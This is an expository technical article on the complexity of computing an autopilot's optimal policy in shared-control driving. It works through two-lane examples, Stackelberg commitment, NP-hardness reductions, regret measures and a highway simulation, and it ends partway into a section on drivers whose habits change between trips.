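# Computing an autopilot's best policy when the human driver adapts to it

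## The shared-control driving problem and why a fixed driver makes it easy

In shared-control driving, an automated system, the autopilot, drives a car while a human keeps the power to take over. The autopilot has to choose its manoeuvres with the driver's possible interventions in mind. Researchers in artificial intelligence and control theory treat this as a planning problem. They specify a road, a reward for getting somewhere quickly and safely, and a model of what the driver does, then look for the way of driving that earns the most reward. The difficulty depends heavily on the model of the driver. If the driver has settled habits that stay the same whatever the autopilot does, a computer can quickly find the autopilot's best behaviour with methods that go back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. No efficient method is known to work in every case when the driver's habits respond to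 the autopilot or change unpredictably.

Much of the theory comes from two papers by overlapping groups. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies a driver who misjudges the road and reacts to the autopilot's way of driving. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a driver whose habits change from one trip to the next, for instance while getting used to a new autopilot feature. Both papers use the car as an example of a task that a person and a machine carry out together. According to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight*, a plain-language summary of this work, people change as they learn to work with an AI system, and joint performance can get much worse if the system does not adjust.

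### States, joint actions and a shared reward

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes decisions made step by step. A state records everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, such as the car's lane, its distance along the road, and whether it has crashed. At each step the autopilot and the driver both pick an action, and the pair of choices is called the joint action. The state and the joint action determine the probability of each possible next state. They also determine the reward, a number that is higher for faster and safer travel.

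The autopilot and the driver receive the same reward, so their goals don't conflict. Any problems come from how their behaviours combine.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues model the driver's power to take over as what they call an intervention game. The driver has one action that does nothing and lets the autopilot's action through, while any other action overrides the autopilot's. Each override subtracts a penalty from the reward to represent the effort of taking control. Without this penalty, the driver might as well drive manually all the time.

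A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The autopilot and the driver each have one, though the driver's policy is a description of habits, such as taking over one time in five in the fast lane. Neither policy changes during an episode, which is one complete trip, but either may change afterwards. A fixed driver is one whose policy stays the same whatever the autopilot does. An adapting driver's policy changes over time, in response to the autopilot or for other reasons.

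### Averaging the driver out

Radanovic and colleagues remark that standard MDP planning finds the autopilot's best policy when the driver is fixed and known. This works by treating the driver as part of the autopilot's environment.

Write s for the state, a for the autopilot's action, b for the driver's action, and d(b | s) for the probability that the driver picks b in state s. The original model has a reward r(s, a, b) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b), where s′ is the next state. Now average over what the driver might do:

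R(s, a) = Σ_b d(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b d(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The driver's action b no longer appears on the left-hand sides. The problem is now an ordinary MDP with a single decision-maker, in which the driver's interventions act as another source of randomness, like a patch of ice.

Dynamic programming then solves it from the end of the trip backwards. Let V_k(s) be the most the autopilot can expect to earn from state s with k steps to go, and set V_0(s) = 0. For each further step,

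V_k(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P̄(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′) ].

With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. With two steps left, the autopilot considers both the immediate reward and the one-step values just computed, and so on back to the start. This works because the driver's habits are fixed. What the autopilot will do later in the trip doesn't affect how the driver behaves earlier, so the autopilot can choose its last actions first and never revise them.

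The calculation takes little computation. Take a road with 100 states, 5 autopilot actions, 6 driver actions (the same 5 plus doing nothing) and a trip of 100 steps. Averaging the transitions takes 100 × 100 × 5 × 6 = 300,000 multiplications, and the backward pass takes about 5 million, which a laptop does in well under a second. Trying every policy in turn would be infeasible, because there are 5^100 (roughly 10^70) policies even if we count only those that pick one definite action per state.

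Such a method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Here, doubling the number of states multiplies the work by about four. Problems that can be solved in polynomial time are usually called "tractable", though solving them can still be slow. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013), a survey that first appeared in 1995, covers MDPs with no fixed end, where later rewards count for progressively less. One can write any such MDP as a linear program (the maximisation of a weighted sum under linear constraints) and solve it in polynomial time, but the methods with that guarantee were so slow that people rarely used them. Practitioners preferred value iteration, which repeats the backward recursion above until the values settle, or policy iteration, which alternates between computing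 the current policy's value and improving the policy wherever a better action exists.

According to the survey, no method was known for MDPs in general that kept the number of arithmetic operations within a fixed power of the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have, though such methods were known for problems without chance. Later results also concern special cases. *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) shows that a standard linear-programming method also meets this bound for problems without chance, and slightly earlier work covers MDPs with a fixed discount rate (the rate at which later rewards lose weight).

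Dimitrakakis and colleagues point out that fixing one party's policy leaves the other with an MDP only if the fixed policy depends on the current state alone. A driver who takes over after two hard brakings within a minute has a regular habit, but the car's lane and position aren't enough to predict when the driver will take over. The usual fix is to include recent brakings in the state. This makes the problem an MDP again, but with more states, and their number can become unmanageable if the driver's habit depends on a long history.

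The problem is also easy when a single planner commands both the human and the machine. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models the two passing control of a system back and forth and sharing one cost, which includes a charge for each takeover. Working backwards from the end shows that the human should attempt to override when the future cost a takeover would save, multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds, is at least the cost of attempting it, unless an agreed handoff would cost even less. That fixed probability describes the machinery rather than the driver's habits, because the recursion also optimises the human's decision to attempt a takeover. Actual drivers do not take instructions from the planner, so here the joint optimum mostly serves as an upper bound on performance.

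### A road with two lanes

A small example shows what changes when the driver adapts. On each trip, the autopilot chooses either the fast lane, which has a reward of 10, or the slow lane, which has a reward of 6. If the driver overrides the autopilot in the fast lane, the car moves to the slow lane and the trip's reward is 4, because an override carries a penalty of 2.

If the driver overrides in the fast lane with fixed probability p, choosing that lane yields 10 with probability 1 − p and 4 with probability p, for an average of 10 − 6p. This beats the slow lane's 6 whenever p is below 2/3. So p is the only information about the driver that the autopilot needs. Its best policy is to choose the fast lane every time if p is below 2/3 and never if p is above it.

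Now suppose that the driver grows warier the more the autopilot uses the fast lane. Let q be the share of the time that the autopilot chooses the fast lane, and let p equal q. The expected reward is

q(10 − 6q) + (1 − q) · 6 = 6 + 4q − 6q².

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it is about 6.67. The best policy is now a mixture, which was never necessary with a fixed driver. The autopilot takes the fast lane one time in three, which is rare enough that the driver usually doesn't intervene.

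An autopilot that treats the driver's last behaviour as fixed will not find this. Suppose it starts by always choosing the fast lane (q = 1). The driver then overrides every time (p = 1), and each trip gives a reward of 4. Taking p = 1 as given, the autopilot computes that the slow lane is better and switches to q = 0, which gives 6. The driver is no longer alarmed and stops overriding (p = 0). The fast lane now appears to give 10, so the autopilot returns to q = 1 and the cycle repeats. Each recalculation is correct for the driver behaviour the autopilot assumes, but the average reward is 5, less than the 6 it would get by always choosing the slow lane.

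Damping the swings does not fix the method. If the autopilot moves q a little at a time towards whichever lane currently looks better, it settles at q = 2/3, where p = 2/3 and the two lanes look equally good. This policy is stable because the autopilot has no reason to change it given the driver's current behaviour, but it has a value of 6, which is lower than the value at q = 1/3.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, show the same gap between a stable policy and the best one in an example nearly as small. It has one state and two actions whose rewards shift with how often the learner uses them. Always playing one of the actions is stable and earns 1/2 per step, while playing the other a quarter of the time earns slightly more. The gap can be small, since their bound on what a learner loses by re-optimising until its policy is stable shrinks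 to zero as the rewards and transitions become less sensitive to the policy. They also ran a simulation closer to shared driving, on a grid where one program steers and others can override it at a penalty to their own reward. Repeated re-optimisation converged when the overriders responded gradually to the steering policy, but not when they responded sharply enough.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, claim the first polynomial-time method for finding the best policy rather than just a stable one. The method estimates how the reward changes with the policy, including the effect of the driver's response, and repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the reward. The guarantee requires that the response vary smoothly with the policy, that every state come up often enough, and that the objective include a bonus for randomised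 behaviour that is strong relative to the response. A driver who switches from never overriding to always overriding at some threshold fails the smoothness condition. A large bonus also means that the method is optimising something other than the original reward.

### Why many states are different

The two-lane problem is still easy because, once the response p = q is known, the expected reward depends on one variable and its maximum is simple to find. So adaptation alone does not make planning hard. One-state problems remain manageable even when the driver strategically works out the best reply to whatever the autopilot has announced. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2023), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, describe such games as roughly tractable when one player can commit to a strategy first.

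The problem becomes hard when there are many states and the driver's response depends on the autopilot's behaviour across all of them. A driver deciding whether to take over before a junction may care what the autopilot will do after it, including at later junctions. Changing the policy at the last junction can then change the driver's behaviour at the first. The backward pass no longer works, because it relied on choosing the autopilot's actions at the end of the trip without affecting what happens at the beginning. With 30 junctions and two options at each, there are over a billion combinations, and in principle the driver might respond differently to any of them.

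A large number of combinations doesn't prove that a problem is hard. The fixed-driver problem had far more, and a laptop still solved it. Proving difficulty requires the theory of NP-hardness. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one might take far longer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for all of them. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

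One shows that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, which is a fast procedure for turning any instance of a problem already known to be hard into an instance of the new one. Here, the procedure might produce a road and a driver, chosen so that the autopilot's best policy reveals the answer to the original instance. Translating the driving problem into a hard problem would not show that driving is hard, because one can translate easy problems into hard ones too.

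Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that planning for a driver who best-responds to the autopilot is NP-hard in general. Zhang and colleagues report the same for games with many states more broadly, where the power to commit no longer guarantees tractability. Both results concern exact answers in the worst case, so many particular roads may still be easy to plan for.

### Planning and learning

So far we have studied planning, where the autopilot is given the driver's response and the only question is how long it takes to compute the best policy. In learning, the autopilot isn't told how the driver will change, so it picks a policy for a trip, observes how the driver behaved, and picks again. Radanovic and colleagues study a version in which the autopilot has full information about the road and the rewards, and observes the driver's whole policy after each trip. It lacks only the driver's policy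 for the upcoming trip. Even so, they show that if this policy can change abruptly between trips, an efficient learning algorithm would also efficiently solve a parity-learning problem widely believed to be intractable.

They measure how well an algorithm learns by its regret, which is the total reward lost over all trips compared with the best single policy in hindsight, assuming the driver's behaviour would have been the same. An algorithm learns well if its regret grows more slowly than the number of trips, so that the loss per trip shrinks towards zero. Policy regret measures the same loss but accounts for how the driver would have behaved had the autopilot used the comparison policy. The two are equal for a fixed driver but differ greatly on the two-lane road with p = q, as these per-trip figures show.

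| Autopilot's behaviour | Reward earned | Best in hindsight, driver's behaviour held | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast (q = 1) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Always slow (q = 0) | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Swinging between the two | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Holding q = 2/3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Holding q = 1/3 | 6.67 | 8 | 1.33 | 0 |

The best policy, q = 1/3, has a regret of 1.33 on every trip. Its driver overrides only a third of the time, and if that behaviour stayed fixed, always using the fast lane would give a reward of 8 per trip. In fact, the driver would respond by overriding every time. The stable policy, q = 2/3, has no regret but gives a lower reward. Radanovic and colleagues concede that regret can become less useful when the driver adapts, and they need a further assumption about the MDP before low regret implies a good joint result. Regret is attractive because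 the autopilot can compute it from what the driver actually did. Policy regret also depends on what the driver would have done under policies the autopilot never tried, which can't be worked out from past trips without a model of the driver.

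## A driver who misjudges the road and best-responds to the autopilot

The two-lane road example used a formula for the driver's wariness, p = q, without explaining why anyone would behave that way. Dimitrakakis and colleagues instead derive the driver's behaviour from beliefs. Their driver has the same goals as the autopilot but mistaken beliefs about the road, perhaps because people give too much weight to rare events such as crashes. The driver responds to the autopilot's policy in the way that is best according to those beliefs. They call the model a multi-view decision process.

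### One reward and two beliefs

The model is the shared MDP of the previous section with a second set of transition probabilities. The autopilot knows the true probabilities, μ1, while the driver believes they are μ2. The shared reward is between 0 and 1 at each step and is discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step. The same pair of policies can have a high expected discounted reward under μ1 and a very low one under μ2.

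The autopilot moves first, committing to a policy for the whole trip, and the driver learns that policy. This makes the interaction a Stackelberg game, with the autopilot as leader and the driver as follower. The driver then adopts a best response, meaning a policy with the highest expected reward under μ2. If the autopilot's policy depends only on the current state, the driver can find a best response by the same averaging as before. The autopilot has the harder problem of choosing the policy whose best response leads to the most reward under μ1. Dimitrakakis and colleagues treat the best response as the point a driver reaches after adapting for long enough, not as something real drivers compute by solving an MDP.

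On the two-lane road, the fast lane is worth 10, the slow lane is worth 6, and overriding into the slow lane reduces the reward by 2. Suppose the driver overestimates the risk of a crash and thinks the fast lane is worth only 3. Suppose also that the driver and the autopilot choose at the same time, so the driver knows the probability q that the autopilot takes the fast lane but not what it will do this time. The driver expects 3q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 3q from not overriding and 6 − 2 = 4 from overriding, and so has no reason to override if q is at most 2/3. If q = 2/3 and the driver doesn't override, the true expected reward is about 8.67. An autopilot that always chooses the slow lane earns 6, and one that always chooses the fast lane earns 4 because the driver overrides every time.

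At exactly 2/3 the driver is indifferent. Dimitrakakis and colleagues assume that ties go against the autopilot, so it can get arbitrarily close to 8.67 but not reach it. Most of the other work below assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Timing matters more than the tie-breaking rule. If the driver can watch the car start to change lanes before deciding, randomising no longer helps, because the driver compares 3 with 4 and overrides.

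Even with a shared reward, the problem isn't simple, because a disagreement about facts can have the same effect as a disagreement about goals. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that any two-player general-sum stochastic game (a game played over many states, in which each player has a separate reward) can be translated into a multi-view decision process in polynomial time. In a simple version of the translation, a joint action worth 6 to the autopilot and −4 to the driver is followed by one of two added states, one with a reward of 6 and the other with a reward of −4, both leading to the same place. Under μ1 the car passes through the first, and under μ2 it passes through the second, so each party expects what it would have received in the original game. This version works for policies that look only at the current state. An autopilot with a memory could exploit this construction by making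 promises conditional on an event that only the driver expects.

### Why the current state is not enough

Suppose a trip earns 5 with the autopilot on. A shortcut near the end would add 1, but the driver believes it is icy and would subtract 10. Once the car reaches the shortcut, the driver has no time to take over. If the driver switches the autopilot off at the start, the trip earns 3.

The backward pass starts at the shortcut. Taking it gives 6 and skipping it gives 5, so the autopilot plans to take it. At the start of the trip, the driver therefore expects 5 − 10 = −5 from leaving the autopilot on. The driver switches it off, and the trip earns 3. If the autopilot had committed to skipping the shortcut, the driver would have left it on and the trip would have earned 5.

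The driver's first action depends on the autopilot's later policy, as at the junctions described earlier, so the current state alone no longer determines what happens next. Dimitrakakis and colleagues note that the problem becomes Markov again if the state also includes everything the autopilot has committed to do for the rest of the trip, but this makes the number of states enormous.

Memory also becomes useful. In an ordinary MDP, some policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting point. Dimitrakakis and colleagues give an example in their model where no such policy exists and the best one depends on the states already visited. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) give the basic reason in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, a study of commitment over many steps. A policy can penalise the other party for an action only if it records that action. For example,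 an autopilot with a memory could offer a gentle last stretch only to a driver who had not intervened earlier.

### What ignoring the driver's beliefs can cost

A naive autopilot plans as if the driver also believed μ1. It computes the jointly best pair of policies, follows its own, and expects the driver to follow the other. On the two-lane road it earns 4, while the best commitment earns about 8.67. With a driver whose beliefs were correct, the autopilot could earn 10. These three values come in the same order in every multi-view decision process, though they may be equal.

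Dimitrakakis and colleagues bound the naive autopilot's loss, relative to the jointly best pair, by

2γ‖μ1 − μ2‖ / (1 − γ)².

‖μ1 − μ2‖ measures how badly the driver misjudges the road. It is the largest value, over all states and joint actions, of the sum of absolute differences between the true and believed probabilities of each next state.

The bound comes from comparing the value of any fixed pair of policies under μ1 and μ2. An error at one step affects all future reward, which is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), and errors can occur at every step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ) after discounting. The two values therefore differ by at most half the bound. The jointly best pair can look worse to the driver than it is by up to that amount. The driver abandons it only for an alternative that looks at least as good. That alternative can be worse than it looks by up to the same amount,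 so the total loss is at most the bound.

At γ = 0.95, the value in the paper's simulations, the bound is 760 × ‖μ1 − μ2‖. The total reward of a trip can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the bound is uninformative unless ‖μ1 − μ2‖ is below about 0.026, which corresponds to misjudging the chance of a crash by about 1.3 percentage points. If the crash risk is 0.1% per step and the driver believes it is 2.5%, the driver overestimates the probability of crashing by 2.4 percentage points and underestimates the probability of not crashing by the same amount. The difference ‖μ1 − μ2‖ is then 0.048, and the bound on the loss is about 36, which is more than the maximum total reward.

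A second bound depends on how the driver acts. It multiplies γ/(1 − γ)², or 380 at γ = 0.95, by the distance between the driver's actual response and the response assumed by the autopilot's policy. That distance weights each state by the driver's influence there, meaning how much the driver's actions can change the next state's probabilities. A driver who wrongly believes the road is icy, but would drive the same way without that belief, causes no loss, and the bound is correctly zero. The bound is not useful for a driver who reliably overrides the autopilot where its policy assumed no override. If the override determines where the car goes, the distance can be as high as 4 and the bound 1,520.

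Under a further condition, taking the driver's beliefs into account must beat the naive policy. The autopilot shifts part of the way towards the best reply to the driver's present behaviour, stopping before the driver changes that behaviour. It gains most when the shift makes a large difference but the driver believes the difference is small. Two of the three reviewers of Dimitrakakis and colleagues' paper for the NIPS machine-learning conference found these results hard to interpret, and one asked whether the bounds were informative at all. Judging by the arithmetic above, the first bound is seldom informative when γ is near 1.

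### Why the best commitment is hard to find

The hardness result follows because general-sum stochastic games can be written as multi-view decision processes, and Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, had already proved that finding the best commitment in those games is NP-hard. They needed different reductions depending on how much the leader can remember.

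The hardness proof for a leader with no memory starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. The problem is to decide, given a list of clauses such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true", whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

In the game, each clause is a state, and each variable is a state that many clauses share. Chance picks the clause. The leader earns 1 there if the follower cooperates, which it will do only if the leader has committed to a suitable value at one of the clause's three variables. If setting x to true would satisfy the clause, the follower can take a sure payoff of 1 and end the game, or cooperate and move to x, where it gets 1 only if the leader plays "true". If setting x to false would satisfy the clause, cooperating ends the game and gives the follower nothing, while refusing leads to x, where the follower gains if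 the leader ever plays "true". The leader can average 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

A road version would have many slip roads (the clauses) feeding a few shared junctions (the variables). On one slip road the driver leaves the autopilot alone only if it will give way at a certain junction, and on another only if it will go first there. An autopilot that looks only at the current state must act the same way at a junction whichever slip road it came from, so it needs one set of junction rules that meets the driver's condition on every slip road.

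Giving the autopilot a short memory doesn't make its best policy easier to compute. Letchford and colleagues insert a run of h empty states before each variable, so an autopilot that remembers only h steps has forgotten the clause by the time it reaches the variable. This proof fails if memory is unlimited, because the autopilot can then give way after one slip road and go first after another.

For that case they adapt a reduction from the knapsack problem, where one has to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. For example, an autopilot might have three manoeuvres available on a trip, which gain it 6, 5 and 4. The driver wrongly thinks they are dangerous, and they annoy the driver by 4, 3 and 2 respectively. Before setting off, the driver looks at what the autopilot has committed to and switches it off if the total annoyance is above 5, in which case the autopilot gains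 nothing.

| Manoeuvres committed to | Gain if the autopilot stays on | Annoyance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 6 | 4 | gains 6 |
| 6 and 5 | 11 | 7 | switched off |
| 6 and 4 | 10 | 6 | switched off |
| 5 and 4 | 9 | 5 | gains 9 |
| all three | 15 | 9 | switched off |

Taking the manoeuvre with the largest gain first leaves no room for any other and yields 6, while the best choice omits it and yields 9. Ranking the manoeuvres by gain per unit of annoyance finds the 9 but fails in other cases. If one manoeuvre gains 2 for an annoyance of 1 and another gains 5 for an annoyance of 5, this rule picks the first, leaving no room for the second, and yields 2 when 5 was possible. No known polynomial-time method always finds the best combination. Memory doesn't help here because the manoeuvres affect one another only through the driver's decision at the start, when there is nothing yet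 to remember.

The reduction prevents the autopilot from benefiting by performing a manoeuvre only some of the time. Each manoeuvre needs the driver's consent before it happens. If the driver declines, the autopilot can still impose the annoyance the manoeuvre would have caused, but gains nothing by doing so. If the autopilot has committed to imposing it for certain, the driver may as well consent. If the threat is less than certain, declining causes less annoyance on average, so the driver declines and the autopilot gains nothing.

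Knapsack is NP-hard, but a standard method gets within any chosen percentage of the best total in polynomial time. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, show that a similar approximation is possible for computing the best commitment in games where the players take turns and chance intervenes, provided that the input lists every possible course of play as a separate branch of a tree. This requirement is a serious limitation for driving, because a trip of 100 steps with two possible outcomes at each has 2^100 branches, even if the road itself has only 100 states.

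### Backward induction with linear programs

With a single decision and one follower, solving one linear program for each action the follower could take finds the leader's best commitment, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a comparison of results in game theory and reinforcement learning. Dimitrakakis and colleagues do this calculation at every state, working backwards from the end of the trip.

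Let Q1(s, a, b) be the expected reward, from now to the end, of the joint action (a, b) in state s under the autopilot's beliefs, and let Q2(s, a, b) be the same under the driver's. For each driver action b, the autopilot looks for action probabilities π(a | s) that

maximise Σ_a π(a | s) · Q1(s, a, b)

subject to Σ_a π(a | s) · Q2(s, a, b) ≥ Σ_a π(a | s) · Q2(s, a, b̂) for every other driver action b̂.

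The constraint makes b the driver's best response. The autopilot solves one such program for each b and keeps the solution with the highest value. On the two-lane road, the program for "sit still" maximises 10q + 6(1 − q) subject to 6 − 3q ≥ 4, which gives q = 2/3 and a value of about 8.67. The program for "override" has a value of 4, so the autopilot keeps the first solution. For the road from the previous section, with 100 states, 100 steps and 6 driver actions, the method solves 60,000 small programs of five unknowns each, which takes a modest amount of computation.

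The resulting policy is subgame perfect over the finite horizon, which means that the same reasoning would choose the rest of the plan again from any state. This rules out promises that the autopilot would later prefer not to keep, which are precisely the ones that make commitment useful. In the shortcut example, the method would plan to take the shortcut because that is the better choice on arrival, and it would earn 3 when a commitment could earn 5.

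*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) proves the general point that recomputing the leader's choice at a single stage in this way can turn an optimal commitment into a suboptimal one, even when the calculation uses the follower's correct long-term values. Its example is the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. Under backward induction, the game ends at once with 1 for the leader and 0 for the follower, although longer play could give them 2 and 4.

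Dimitrakakis and colleagues describe their method as approximate and say that it may cycle without settling on one policy when the trip has no fixed end. A reviewer objected that the method has no guarantee of how close its result is to the optimum.

Dibangoye and colleagues do offer such a guarantee. Their planner builds the commitment forwards from the start of the trip. For every way the follower might have behaved so far, it tracks the probabilities of the present situation and of the reward each party has earned. It works out which behaviour the follower would choose only once the commitment is complete. This turns the leader's problem into an MDP whose states are sets of possibilities, and their algorithms get within any chosen margin of the optimum. The sets can grow very fast, even after the planner discards possibilities that others dominate. The guarantee doesn't limit the running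 time, and they prove that even the best policy without memory or randomness is NP-hard to find.

### Telling the driver what comes next

So far the driver has learned the autopilot's policy but not the outcomes of its random choices. A signal, such as a dashboard message, can reveal those outcomes. Signals don't benefit the autopilot in a one-shot game against one driver, but over many steps they can make the problem tractable.

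If the driver's limit in the three-manoeuvre example rises from 5 to 6, the best choice without signals is the pair that gains 6 and 4, for a total of 10. With signals, the autopilot can commit to the manoeuvres that gain 5 and 4, and add the third on a quarter of the occasions when it comes up. Each time it comes up, the autopilot tells the driver whether this is one of those occasions. If it is, the threat is certain and the driver consents. Otherwise, nothing happens. The driver's expected annoyance at the start of the trip is 3 + 2 + 4/4 = 6, which equals the limit, and the gain is 5 + 4 + 6/4 = 10.5. When the autopilot can use fractions of a manoeuvre, ranking by gain per unit of annoyance is always optimal, so the knapsack problem reduces to sorting a list.

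*Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* contains the general version of this. For each point in the game, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer consider a curve showing the most the leader can get for each amount the follower gets. With signals, the leader can toss a coin between two plans and hide the result from the follower until it is needed, so any average of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. The curve is therefore concave, and a sequence of binary searches finds the best point on it. Their method computes the exact optimum in polynomial time when the players take turns and the game has a fixed end. Bošanský and colleagues had left open whether this was possible without listing every course of play.

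An example from Letchford and colleagues, put in driving terms, shows that the timing of the signal matters. A driver first decides whether to engage the autopilot, and declining is worth 2 to the driver. A driver who engages it can then accept or refuse a manoeuvre worth 2 to the autopilot and 1 to the driver. If the driver refuses, the autopilot provides a comfortable final stretch half the time, which is worth 3 to the driver and nothing to the autopilot.

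- If the autopilot announces the final stretch just before the manoeuvre, the driver refuses when the stretch is coming and accepts when it isn't. The driver averages 2, which is enough to engage the autopilot, and the autopilot averages 1.
- If it announces it before the driver engages, then on the occasions without a comfortable stretch the driver expects only 1 and declines. The autopilot gets nothing.
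- If it announces it after the manoeuvre, the driver always refuses, since half a chance of 3 is better than 1. The autopilot again gets nothing.

The method of Zhang and colleagues also relies on threats. If a follower ignores a recommendation, the leader punishes them as harshly as it can for the rest of the game. A rational follower never triggers this punishment, so the threat is harmless in theory, but a real driver who misses a message would trigger it.

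In an intervention game the autopilot and the driver act at the same moment, so the turn-taking result doesn't cover it. Gan and colleagues handle simultaneous moves and private observations, as long as both parties learn after each step what has happened. For a trip of fixed length, their algorithm gets within ε of the best commitment in time polynomial in 1/ε. For each state, it computes the set of value pairs the two parties could end up with. If what happened stays hidden, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is at least as hard as NP-hard and probably harder.

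| Setting | Commitment without signals | Commitment with signals |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | polynomial time | polynomial time, no extra gain |
| Many states, no memory or a fixed amount | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Many states, full memory, turn-taking, fixed end | NP-hard | exact, in polynomial time |
| Many states, full memory, simultaneous moves, fixed end | NP-hard | within ε, in time polynomial in 1/ε |

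These algorithms assume that both parties agree on the transition probabilities and differ in their rewards. Such games can be translated into the problem of a driver who misjudges the road, so their hardness results apply to that problem too, but the algorithms don't automatically carry over. An extension looks plausible, because the set of achievable value pairs still makes sense when each party computes its value from its own beliefs, but neither paper proves one.

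### Other drivers who make commitment hard

Differences in patience can also make the problem hard. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul et al., 2026) studies two players with exactly opposed rewards who differ in their patience. If the players were equally patient, this would be a classical game in which it doesn't matter who announces a strategy first, and policies without memory or randomness would be enough. With unequal patience, the player who commits first may need both memory and randomness. Finding the best commitment also becomes NP-hard for policies that depend on the state alone, or on the state and the number of steps taken.

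The problem gets easier if the leader can pay the follower to accept a plan. If their discount factors aren't too close together, it is then no harder than solving the classical game, for which no polynomial-time method is known, though experts don't expect it to be NP-hard. The only memory the optimal plan needs is a count of the steps so far, but requiring a policy that ignores this count makes the problem NP-hard again, even with payments. The follower in this model accepts or rejects the whole plan before the first move. That might fit someone choosing an insurance discount in return for leaving the autopilot on, but not a driver who can grab the wheel halfway.

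Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, considers players who dislike uncertainty itself. Such a player in effect evaluates each option under a pessimistic set of probabilities, with a penalty that limits how pessimistic they can be. Even an approximate solution is NP-hard to compute. The linear programs can solve a single decision because the driver in Dimitrakakis and colleagues' model has the same wrong probabilities whatever the autopilot does, whereas a risk-averse driver's effective probabilities change with the autopilot's policy.

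### The highway simulation

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested their method on a simulated multi-lane highway where faster lanes carry a higher risk of an accident. The driver overestimates that risk by some factor and so prefers a slower lane than is optimal. Trips last 100 steps, γ is 0.95, and rewards range from −10 to 10 before rescaling. In one set of runs they varied the driver's error from none to a factor of 50, and in the other they held that factor at 25 and varied a cost parameter.

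The experiment has six conditions. In three of them, the autopilot has the correct model of the road and is also given the driver's wrong one. PURE runs the backward induction with deterministic actions only, MIXED allows randomised actions, and STAT takes the best single-step policy from PURE's first 25 steps and uses it throughout. The other three are points of comparison, including OPT, in which both parties have the correct model, and HUMAN, in which both act on the driver's wrong model. HUMAN is equivalent to giving the driver full control with no penalty for overriding the autopilot.

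The sixth, NAIVE, is an autopilot that plans with the correct model and wrongly assumes that the driver shares it. The paper's own wording, that the autopilot "assumes that the human's model is correct", could also describe an autopilot that adopts the driver's mistaken beliefs. The reported results rule out that reading, because the driver overrides the autopilot in NAIVE and would have no reason to if they shared the same beliefs. Planning with the correct model also matches the naive policy in the theoretical part of the paper.

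The two-lane road example illustrates what to expect from each condition. The values below come from that example, in which the driver values the fast lane at 3, and not from the simulation.

| Condition | Override costs 2 | Override costs 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 10 | 10 |
| MIXED | 8.67 | 10 |
| PURE and STAT | 6 | 10 |
| HUMAN | 6 | 6 |
| NAIVE | 4 | 10 |

When the penalty for an override is 2, the naive autopilot heads for the fast lane and the driver overrides it, so the car ends up in the slow lane and incurs the penalty. Both would have done better if the autopilot had driven as the driver wished. When the penalty is 3.5, the driver expects 2.5 from overriding and 3 from accepting the fast lane, so the driver does not override and the trip earns the full 10.

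The highway results follow the same pattern. When the cost of overriding was low, NAIVE did worse than HUMAN, so an autopilot with a perfect model of the road was worse than none because its model of the driver was wrong. As the cost rose, every condition except HUMAN approached OPT. Overall, PURE, MIXED and STAT did considerably better than NAIVE and HUMAN, with MIXED slightly ahead. PURE and STAT performed similarly, which suggests that the backward induction usually settled on one policy, though it isn't guaranteed to. A second simulation, in which the two parties gather food and maintain a shelter on a five-by-five grid, gave similar results.

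The highway results don't isolate the effect of the cost of overriding, because the same parameter also set the cost of driving in slower lanes. One reviewer called the experiments cursory, and another wanted tests on real data. The simulated driver also knows the autopilot's full policy and computes an exact best response to it, and PURE, MIXED and STAT receive the driver's beliefs without error. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, relaxes the last assumption. It reports that the autopilot can help without an accurate model of the human's beliefs, though its experiments also used only simulated humans.

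## A driver whose habits change abruptly between trips

A driver might ignore the autopilot's policy, unlike the one in the highway simulation, but have different habits on every trip. This is the learning problem from the first section, where the autopilot sees the driver's policy only after each trip and aims for low regret.

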